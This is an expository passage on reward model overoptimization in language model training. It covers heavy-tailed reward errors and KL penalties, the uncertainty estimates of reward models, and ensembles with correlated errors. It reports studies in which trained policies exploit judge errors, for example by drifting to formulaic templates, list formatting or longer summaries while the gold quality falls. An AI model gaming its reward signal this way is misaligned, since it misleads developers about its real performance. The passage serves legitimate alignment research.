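The worked example used bell curves, which make extreme errors very rare. The KL penalty's weakness against heavy-tailed errors is easiest to see with numbers. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, such as e^(−x) or e^(−x/100).

Suppose the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance that an answer scores above x. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. If a new policy writes such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, they contribute at least 1% × 1,000 = 10 to its average score, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08. Scores above a million occur once in a trillion of the starting policy's answers. A new policy that writes these answers once in 100,000 times gets the same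 10 points from them, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. By producing ever rarer answers, a policy can therefore get the same increase for almost no KL penalty. If these high scores are errors, its answers are on average no better than before.

This trick fails when the tail is light. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), adding 10 points in either of these ways requires a KL divergence of about 10.

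Reinforcement learning won't necessarily find a policy that exploits a heavy tail, since other policies may also score well. But the problem also arises without KL divergence. Suppose a system accepts any answer above a certain score, and the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, which itself has a much lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the average for all answers. An enormous score then almost always comes from one enormous error and is no evidence of the answer's quality.

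Developers could cap the scores, which would make heavy tails impossible. But Kwa and colleagues point out that capping causes trouble when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. A cap would likewise understate the risk of a gene release with a small chance of doing enormous damage.

The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. If the models' errors were also independent of quality, quality should eventually recover as the penalty weakens, as it does in the worked example. But Gao and colleagues found that quality fell.

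Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on the quality of the answer. They give an example in which the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes errors with a variance of 4 on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the answers with extreme scores are mediocre, because only mediocre answers can be badly overrated. Alternatively, a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or the models that Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

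### Why ordinary test error measures the wrong answers

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works perfectly, the resulting policy has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(score/λ) / Z,

where λ is the strength of the penalty and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the score is in the exponent, errors in it multiply. With λ = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 makes it e⁵, or about 148, times likelier relative to the other answers than it should be. Underrating an answer by 0.5 makes it 148 times less likely. The policy can usually do without one underrated answer, but a few overrated ones can take it over.

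In the worked example, weakening the penalty from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 raises the share of unfamiliar answers from 6% to 95%. The average score rises from 1.5 to 9.6, but average true quality rises only from 1 to 2.

A developer who tested this reward model on the starting policy's answers would see almost none of this, because unfamiliar answers account for only 14% of the mean squared error on such a test. Halving the typical error on familiar answers would cut the measured error by about 65%, but the answers that come to dominate the policy's output would still be just as overrated.

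Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze this effect in a small mathematical model. Each input is a long list of random numbers, and its true reward depends on a single weighted sum of them (hence the name "single-index" model). A two-layer network first has to discover the weights, and then the curve that turns the sum into a reward. The researchers judge the network by the true reward its policy earns. The error they need to control is therefore not the ordinary average but

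average of e^(true reward/λ) × (error)²,

which gives the most weight to inputs that a good policy would choose.

Lowering λ concentrates the policy on high-reward inputs, which is the point of training, but also magnifies the network's mistakes about those inputs. One of the paper's bounds on the lost reward includes a term for limited data. If the true reward has a rounded peak, like a parabola's, halving λ multiplies that term by about 2.6. The term shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so offsetting the increase would take about 45 times as many samples, and possibly more, depending on how well the data cover the policy's choices. These are upper limits in a simplified setting, so real losses may be smaller.

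The bound assumes that training weights each sample by its observed reward. The guarantee is weaker if developers compute the weights from an earlier, imperfect reward model. Such weights can concentrate training on a narrow region that the earlier model happened to score highly, leaving the new model with little data about the rest. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to overoptimization.

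Their results are also evidence against searching hard too early. While the network is still discovering which features matter, a very low λ makes it learn from a few misleading high-reward samples. They recommend starting with a moderate λ and lowering it once the network has found the right features.

### Measurements on recent models

Overoptimization still occurs with newer models, and it can start quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained to predict a stronger model's numerical scores. The policy was overoptimizing this reward model within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Updating the reward model corrected its scores, but the policy overoptimized each new version just as fast. A reward model that also learned from the stronger model's written feedback was considerably more robust.

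Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the whole rise and fall in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a list of written criteria. It is a different kind of judge from a network with a linear head, but a policy can exploit its errors in the same way. Every 20 steps, the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to medical or scientific questions from separate benchmarks. The table gives the gold judge's peak scores and its average scores over the last third of training.

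| Policy | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

With the largest policy, the medical score from the gold judge, Claude, peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges couldn't make their scores move in opposite directions. Claude's errors might have changed as the policy changed, and the scores alone can't rule that out. But the answers had also become more uniform and formulaic, as one would expect if the policy had found a template that satisfied the criteria.

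During those last 200 steps, the reward on the training questions averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science. A developer who watched only the reward would not have noticed that the answers were getting worse.

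## Whether a reward model can tell when it does not know

If developers could see which scores were likely to be wrong, they could have people check those answers before a policy learned from them. A reward model's predicted preferences don't reliably identify these scores. A predicted 50% chance that evaluators will prefer one plan to another can mean either that people are evenly split or that the model has learned nothing relevant to the choice.

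### Disagreement and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however many ratings developers collected. In preference data, it comes from evaluators' mistakes and from differences in what they want. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more ratings would reduce it.

Suppose ten reward models fit the ratings equally well. Given two plans to keep slugs off lettuces, all ten predict a 50% chance that evaluators will prefer plan A to plan B. Given two gene-release plans, five predict 95% and the other five predict 5%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs.

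The variance of a yes-or-no choice with probability p is p(1 − p). *RewardUQ* gives a standard way to divide it up:

total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average of p(1 − p) over the models.

Variance between the models' predictions reflects ignorance, and the average of p(1 − p) reflects disagreement among evaluators.

| | Average prediction | Ignorance | Disagreement | Total |
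|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug plans | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gene-release plans | 50% | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

More ratings of the slug plans would not change the prediction, but ratings of the gene-release plans could show which five models were right. A developer who had trained only one of the ten models would see a prediction of either 95% or 5% for the gene-release plans, and could not tell from it that an equally good model predicts the opposite.

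### Estimating how much evaluators disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a reward model that estimates disagreement directly. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as who the evaluator was or which instructions that person had. Their model gives each answer a range of values instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

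P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices that evaluators made. If two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favor the answer with the higher mean. With standard deviations of 3, it predicts only 59%.

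An ordinary reward model cannot express such a spread, and the disagreement can distort its ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an ordinary model ranks answers by their average rate of winning against the others. In their example, answers are numbered from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. An answer at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, which could stand for two equal groups of evaluators.

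The alternative at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average. One group prefers it to 90% of the alternatives, but for the other group it only ties with the other worthless ones, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. The alternative at 0.4 also wins half, so an ordinary reward model ranks the two as equals. The distributional model correctly gave wide ranges to alternatives above 0.8.

The method also worked on Anthropic's collection of human judgments, in which some evaluators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of variation in value that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of values for each answer. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness judgments and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness judgments. It fell to 0.53 for a model trained on both sets mixed without labels.

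They say they are not trying to model uncertainty from limited data. For an unrated gene-release plan, the network extrapolates σ in the same way as μ. If evaluators mostly agreed about the plans that the network represents as similar, it will predict agreement about this one too. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate ignorance separately, from how much the predictions of several models differ.

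### Ignorance in a Bayesian linear head

Developers can also estimate a single reward model's uncertainty by keeping track of every head that is consistent with the ratings. *RewardUQ* describes a common version, which leaves the language model fixed. In its notation, the score is θ · z, where θ is the linear head and z is the representation (h in the earlier formulas).

Before any ratings, each weight in θ follows a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1/λ. This is the prior. The ratings then narrow the range of plausible heads. An approximation due to Laplace treats the result as another bell curve, centered on the best-fitting head, with covariance H⁻¹. The matrix H is

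H = λI + Σ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the rated pairs. (The exact approximation multiplies each pair's term by p(1 − p), so that pairs with a predictable winner count for less. *RewardUQ* leaves this out to save computation.) The uncertainty of a score is its standard deviation over the plausible heads:

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for how orderly a plan reads and one for how much it affects wild insects. Evaluators compare 100 pairs of slug plans. The plans in each pair differ by 1 in orderliness and have the same effect on insects, so every difference is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). With λ = 1,

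H = diag(1 + 100, 1 + 0) = diag(101, 1).

A plan at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/101) ≈ 0.10, and a plan at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. If evaluators compared 400 such pairs, the uncertainty at (1, 0) would fall to 0.05, but at (0, 1) it would stay at 1, its value before any ratings.

This correctly shows that the ratings contain no information about insects. It also separates ignorance from disagreement, because swapping the winner and loser of a pair leaves H unchanged. The uncertainty would be 0.10 whether evaluators always agreed, split evenly, or all made the same mistake. A low value means evaluators have compared many plans that differ in this respect, but their judgments may still have been bad.

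The more serious problem arises before the calculation, because the network's representation can leave out what makes a plan unusual. Suppose the network represents a gene-release plan as (1, 0), because the plan reads as orderly and the network does not encode its effect on insects. The plan's uncertainty is then 0.10, the same as for a slug plan at (1, 0), however strange its consequences would be. The formula uses nothing about the plan except z, so changing λ or adding slug ratings cannot give the two plans different uncertainties. Any other method that uses only the representation will also fail to distinguish them.

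A real language model has been trained on a good deal of writing about ecology and would probably represent the two plans differently. The risk is greatest for consequences that can't be inferred from the wording or from anything in pretraining.

Another difficulty is that two scores can each be very uncertain even when the difference between them is not. Suppose two gene-release plans are at (1, 5) and (0, 5). Each score has an uncertainty of about 5, but the plans differ only by (1, 0), so the uncertainty of the difference between their scores is 0.10. The relevant uncertainty is 0.10 when choosing between the plans, but 5 when deciding whether to release anything at all.

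Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that the uncertainty of a single score isn't well defined when the data are comparisons. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes no preferences, so two reward models can give very different scores and still agree on every preference. It would be a mistake to count that difference as uncertainty. The paper avoids the problem by using a model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference between their scores.

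### Distance from the rated answers

A Bayesian linear head also does not account for where the rated answers were in the representation. In the example, H would have been the same if the slug plans had been at (51, 0) and (50, 0), far from (1, 0). This is fine if value is linear in the representation, but otherwise evaluators' ratings of extremely orderly plans may be a poor guide to the value of ordinary ones.

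*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as distance-aware if its uncertainty rises steadily with an input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers are not distance-aware, because their confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes. They can therefore make a very confident prediction about an input very unlike the training data.

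Liu and colleagues ask what a model should predict where it has no data, if the aim is to limit the worst possible loss. With two options the answer is 50%. A prediction of 50% has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 whichever option turns out to be right. A prediction of 95% has a loss of 0.05 if it is right and 3.00 if it is wrong. The safest overall prediction is therefore a mixture:

prediction = P(familiar) × learned prediction + P(unfamiliar) × 50%.

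If the learned prediction is 95% but there is only a 20% chance that the input is familiar, the mixture gives 59%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is conservative, since the worst case may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. The rule also makes a 50% prediction ambiguous again, so the uncertainty has to be reported separately.

Their method, SNGP, changes a network in two places. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples. The similarity between two representations at distance d is e^(−d²/2). In the simplest case, with one training example and no noise, the variance of the prediction is 1 − e^(−d²). The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and above 0.999 at a distance of 3, in every direction.

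The other change is meant to stop the network from giving very different inputs nearly the same representation, a problem known as feature collapse. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. SNGP limits how fast each correction can change. If two inputs move apart by 1, their corrections may differ by at most α, where α is below 1. After n blocks, under certain conditions,

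(1 − α)ⁿ × input distance ≤ representation distance ≤ (1 + α)ⁿ × input distance.

With 30 blocks and α = 0.1, the representations keep at least 4% of the original distance. With α = 0.5, they are guaranteed to keep only about a billionth of it, which is no real protection. Liu and colleagues say that strictly preserving distances is impossible when the representation has fewer dimensions than the input, and that it would probably make the network generalize worse.

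The theory also needs a suitable measure of distance. For text, Liu and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning. By that measure a gene-release plan is far from a slug plan, so a distance-aware model could well flag it, which is an improvement on the linear head. But the model might flag a question about medieval music just as strongly, and might miss a plan that reads like ordinary pest control but has consequences nobody has seen. Domain-invariant training, which teaches a network to represent rated and unrated examples alike, would work directly against this kind of warning.

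Xu and colleagues applied SNGP to an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 6,766 pairs. The model was more uncertain on two outside benchmarks than on data like its training data, and it was less accurate when it was more uncertain. To test how useful the uncertainty estimates were, they sent some of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. In the table, DeepSeek-R1 judged 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs, except in the last column, where it judged all of them.

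| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimates contain information about errors. Sending the most uncertain pairs produced 86% of the possible improvement on RewardBench, compared with 36% for randomly chosen pairs. On RM-Bench, the figures were 69% and 45%.

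Uncertainty estimates also miss many errors. RM-Bench has a hard subset that tests whether a model can resist an appealing style. Sending the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on that subset from 44.9% to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9% on its own. Many of the remaining mistakes must have been on pairs with low uncertainty.

### Detecting unfamiliar outcomes from scores alone

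Developers who use someone else's reward model may have no access to its representations or its training data. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs using only the two scores, by computing

energy = −log(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

The idea comes from image classification, where a high output for a class suggests that an image resembles that class's training examples. High outputs give low energy, so the detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. The researchers tested it on pairs of texts and summaries, some of them translated. Given one familiar pair and one unfamiliar pair, it picked out the unfamiliar one 73% of the time when the summaries were in another language, 63% when the texts were, and 77% when both were, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 60% to 72% of the other.

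The energy detector will probably do worse in the cases that matter most. Adding 3 to both scores lowers the energy by 3 without changing the predicted preference, so the detector depends on the overall level of the scores, which training on pairs does not determine. It also classifies high-scoring answers as familiar, so a policy trained to get high scores will move toward answers that pass the detector, including overrated ones.

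### How well uncertainty predicts error

An early test on language reward models was discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained groups of reward models on human comparisons of summaries and estimated uncertainty from how much the scores differed within each group. One use for such an estimate is active learning, in which developers choose which pairs people rate instead of drawing them at random. Gleave and Irving tested several methods of choosing 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, and none did significantly better than random selection.

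One method chose the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. Gleave and Irving suspect that it mostly found pairs on which people disagree, where one more judgment adds little information. But choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, which should have avoided this problem, did no better.

To find out why, the researchers used a gold reward model, trained on all the human data, to label the training data for new groups of models. For every pair, they could then compare a group's estimated ignorance with its error relative to the gold model. The rank correlation was 0.25 for groups of three models and at most 0.36 for larger groups, and a correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variation in error. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, but the ignorance estimates still did not reliably identify the pairs with large errors.

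Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained network. Their largest network had only about 1.3 billion parameters, and they studied a single task. In earlier work on games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues trained networks from scratch and found that a similar selection method helped in about three quarters of tasks.

*RewardUQ*, a broader and more recent comparison, tests the Bayesian linear head, two kinds of ensemble, and a method that randomly switches off parts of an implicit reward model. The base models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, although the two methods that need the most compute are tested only up to 4 billion. Each method puts a range around every score. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. The evaluation adds credit for confident correct predictions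 and subtracts it for confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small heads did better after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. The base model's size and training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed did much better starting from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than from a general language model. This makes sense given the blind spot, because a fixed network's representations limit both the scores and the uncertainty estimates.

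Improvements shrank as models got larger. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident errors did not fall as quickly as confident correct predictions rose. Small models were also slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they were confident, though most of their predictions were near 50%.

The comparison tests the methods on a fixed benchmark, not while a policy is training. The researchers reasonably wanted to judge the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning, but training a policy against a reward model changes which errors matter. When Xu and colleagues used their uncertainty estimates during training to decide which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when they sent a similar number of randomly chosen pairs.

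### Calibration while a policy is training

The usual loss for reward models is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so training on the right cases tends to produce calibrated predictions. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this benefit does not extend to judges built from general-purpose language models, which are often poor at reporting their uncertainty. The paper says such judges should ask for guidance when they need it, which requires their confidence to be reliable.

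Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured what happens to calibration as a policy changes. Their company, FuturixAI, built a judge with about 26 billion parameters that gives the probability that an answer to a math problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models:

adjusted probability = sigmoid(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

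After choosing a and b, they froze the judge and used its probabilities as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. For comparison, they trained another copy of the policy with a judge that had the same underlying language model, prompt and kind of adjustment, but whose probabilities came from the model's next-word predictions.

Over the 25,600 answers that each policy wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.141 for the comparison judge. The average reward from FuturixAI's judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy had not learned to write wrong answers that scored well. This policy's answers were new to the judge when training began, which makes the result better evidence than a test on a fixed benchmark.

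The judge's calibration error rose to 0.11 when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 89% of the time.

The researchers explain that they chose a and b using answers to problems of mixed difficulty. This matters because the same evidence justifies a lower estimate on hard problems, even if the judge reads every answer equally well. In the labeled data, 36% of the answers were correct, so the odds of a correct answer were 0.36/0.64 = 0.56. If an answer looked good enough to deserve an estimate of 50%, or odds of 1, its appearance must have multiplied the odds by 1.78. On the hard problems, the odds start at 0.17/0.83 = 0.20. Multiplying them by 1.78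 gives 0.36, or a probability of 27%, which is about half the estimate for the mixed problems.

Outside math, the judge had the most trouble with code. Before the adjustment, when it gave a code answer more than a 90% probability of being correct, the answer was correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge can't see a rare case that will make a program fail if it reads the program without running it. A gene-release plan presents much the same difficulty.

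These results come from one training run per reward, with one small policy and a much larger judge. More importantly, the task was math with known answers, and the researchers needed those answers to discover that 0.28 should have been 0.17. They propose correcting the judge with about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. On code, a correction of that size reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The equivalent for gene releases would be about a hundred plans whose results people had already experienced.

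## Whether several reward models together do better than one

An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models whose scores developers combine into one. If one model overrates a gene-release plan and four others don't, the combined score will be closer to the truth than that model's score. Combining scores helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Ways of combining scores

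For k reward models that give an answer the scores r₁, …, r_k, Coste and colleagues compare three rules:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k,
minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k,
penalized mean = mean − w × variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum and the penalized mean are pessimistic rules because they lower an answer's score when the members' scores differ.

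Suppose five reward models score three gene-release plans written for the same request, and w is 0.5.

| Plan | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single high score, while the pessimistic rules rank A above B. None of the three rules lowers C's score, which is correct if C is a good plan but a failure if the five models overrate it for the same reason.

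The members' scores also have to be on the same level. Training on pairs doesn't set the level of the scores for a prompt, so one member's scores could all be 10 points lower than the others'. Ranking by the mean would still work, but that member alone would determine every minimum. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward opposite sides of zero.

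### Two experiments

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, with preference labels from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. The reward models differed only in their random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In the main experiment, each reward model had 44 million parameters.

In best-of-n searches of up to 12,500 answers, selecting answers by the ensemble's minimum score or penalized mean showed no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Selecting by the plain mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

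Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where even the pessimistic rules needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5 times over the course of training on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the penalized mean. The first policy had evidently moved toward answers that some members overrated. An ensemble of four models did nearly as well as one of five, and ensembles still helped when each reward model was about as large as the policy.

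Eisenstein and colleagues made their reward models differ more by pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, which gave 25 per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source.

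The 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 Reddit summaries or assistant answers, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. A model's top-ranked answers also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that didn't. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensembles revealed little because every member started from the same pretrained network.

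Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. The judge preferred the Reddit summary they chose to one from the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. These figures are for the largest reward models, with the scores of each ensemble's members averaged. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell as the training reward rose. This happened most with single models, and it happened with separately pretrained ensembles only when their members were of the smallest size.

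These scores are nearly as encouraging as those of Coste and colleagues, but the answers themselves are less so. In the human preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean score, about 50% of the policy's answers were. Policies trained individually on three of the five ensemble members produced a similar share.

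Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Evaluators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the new summaries went far beyond any they had rated. News summaries instead became shorter and dropped numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could contradict the source.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble would have this problem if all its members represented a gene-release plan much like a slug plan.

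### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies used different labels. Coste and colleagues imitated human disagreement by flipping labels at random. Random flips favor no particular kind of answer, so their effects on separately trained models can largely cancel. But real evaluators have consistent tendencies, such as the slight preference for longer summaries, and every model in the ensemble can learn and exaggerate the same tendency.

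The judges also limited what each study could find. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the judge supplied the training labels, so if it overrated lists, a large increase in lists would have counted as an improvement.

The main judge used by Eisenstein and colleagues was trained on the same data as the reward models, so it had a similar weakness. Scores from their second judge, which was not trained on that data, showed more cases in which moving further from the starting policy made answers worse. They discovered the lists and long summaries by examining the answers, without relying on either judge's score.

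Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy until its objective had roughly stopped improving. They point out that Coste and colleagues instead tracked policies during training, when they may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers within a given KL divergence. So the claim that ensembles nearly eliminate overoptimization holds for a particular judge and amount of training, and mostly for errors that differ between members.

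### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out how much averaging reward models' scores helps when the models' errors are correlated. Suppose J reward models score an answer whose true quality is q, and model j gives it the score q + e_j. The errors average zero over the answers a policy might write, and each has variance σ². The average correlation between two models' errors is ρ.

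The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

Var(mean error) = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If five reward models each have error variance σ², and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ = 0.8, the average of their scores has error variance σ²(0.2 + 0.64) = 0.84σ². If the errors were independent, it would be 0.2σ².

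The effective size of an ensemble is the number of independent models whose mean would have the same variance:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For the five models, it is 5/4.2, or about 1.2. The table gives other cases.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.33 | 1.23 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.50 | 1.25 |

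The effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, so lowering the correlation soon matters more than adding models.

A search makes use of whatever error remains in the mean. If a policy writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score, Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the mean error. The chosen answer's expected shortfall from the best of the K answers is at most twice this. The bound assumes errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's.

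With σ = 1 and K = 1,000 answers, the bound is 3.72 for one model, 3.41 for the five correlated models and 1.66 for five independent ones. The bound would reach 3.72 at about 3,700 answers for the correlated models and at 10¹⁵ for the independent ones. It also covers a policy that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions as the policy adapts. A policy that learns which answers an ensemble overrates may well break those assumptions.

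The members' disagreement has a formula too. If their scores are on the same level, the average variance between them is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

which is 0.16σ² in the example. Together with the 0.84σ² left in the mean, this makes up the whole of σ². Averaging removes exactly the part of the error that shows up as disagreement, and the remaining part does not show up at all. A variance penalty can still help, because in practice some answers have larger individual errors than others. Where the scores differ widely, the mean is also likely to be further off. But the penalty does nothing about an error that is the same in every score.

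### Why nobody can find a shared error in the scores

No cleverer rule for combining the scores would solve this problem. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each answer. (To keep the average error at zero, Afrin and Shihab require h to average zero as well.) Then:

score_j = q + e_j.
Define q′ = q + h and e_j′ = e_j − h for every model j.
Then q′ + e_j′ = q + e_j = score_j.

No calculation based only on the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If five models each give plan C a score of 3, its true quality may be 3, or it may be −10 with every model overrating it by 13. The scores, their variance and their minimum are the same in both cases, and adding a thousand more models with the same error wouldn't change this.

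To tell the cases apart, developers need outside evidence about quality, or an assumption about what kinds of errors the models share. The outside evidence has to be accurate. Suppose developers estimate each model's error by subtracting a separate judge's score from the model's score, and the judge's score is off by η. Every estimated error then contains the same −η, which looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. If the judge's errors are independent of the models' errors, the models' errors will seem more correlated than they are.

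Two outside judges can correct for this if their errors are also independent of each other. Afrin and Shihab confirmed on simulated data that this works, but suitable judges are hard to find. When they tested two reward models built on different language models as possible judges, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A negative correlation, even a weak one, means that the two can't both be accurate measures of quality. The open-ended result is the relevant one for judging a gene release.

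### Measurements on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured effective size with reward models built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. They generated 32 answers to each prompt with a small policy, selected the one with the highest mean score across the ensemble, and used a reward model built on Llama as a stand-in for true quality. The last two columns use a standardized scale.

| Policy | Reward models | Effective size | Overstatement of chosen answer | Shortfall from best answer |
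|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Using them together reduced the overstatement by a third for one policy and by almost half for the other, but reduced the shortfall by only 10% and 16%. A less inflated score is useful, but it doesn't mean that the ensemble chose a much better answer. The true effective size may be somewhat higher than 1.5, because errors by the Llama-based judge would look like errors that the reward models share. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding models from the effect of which models were added.

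Another of their tests used school math problems with known answers, so it needed no learned judge. A weak policy made 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and at least one attempt was right for 44 of them. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score from five reward models gave a right answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the penalized mean and a rule that accounted for correlations each gave 13, and the single reward model that had looked best on separate data gave 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the mean. Compared with the average single model, the ensemble raised the share of right choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

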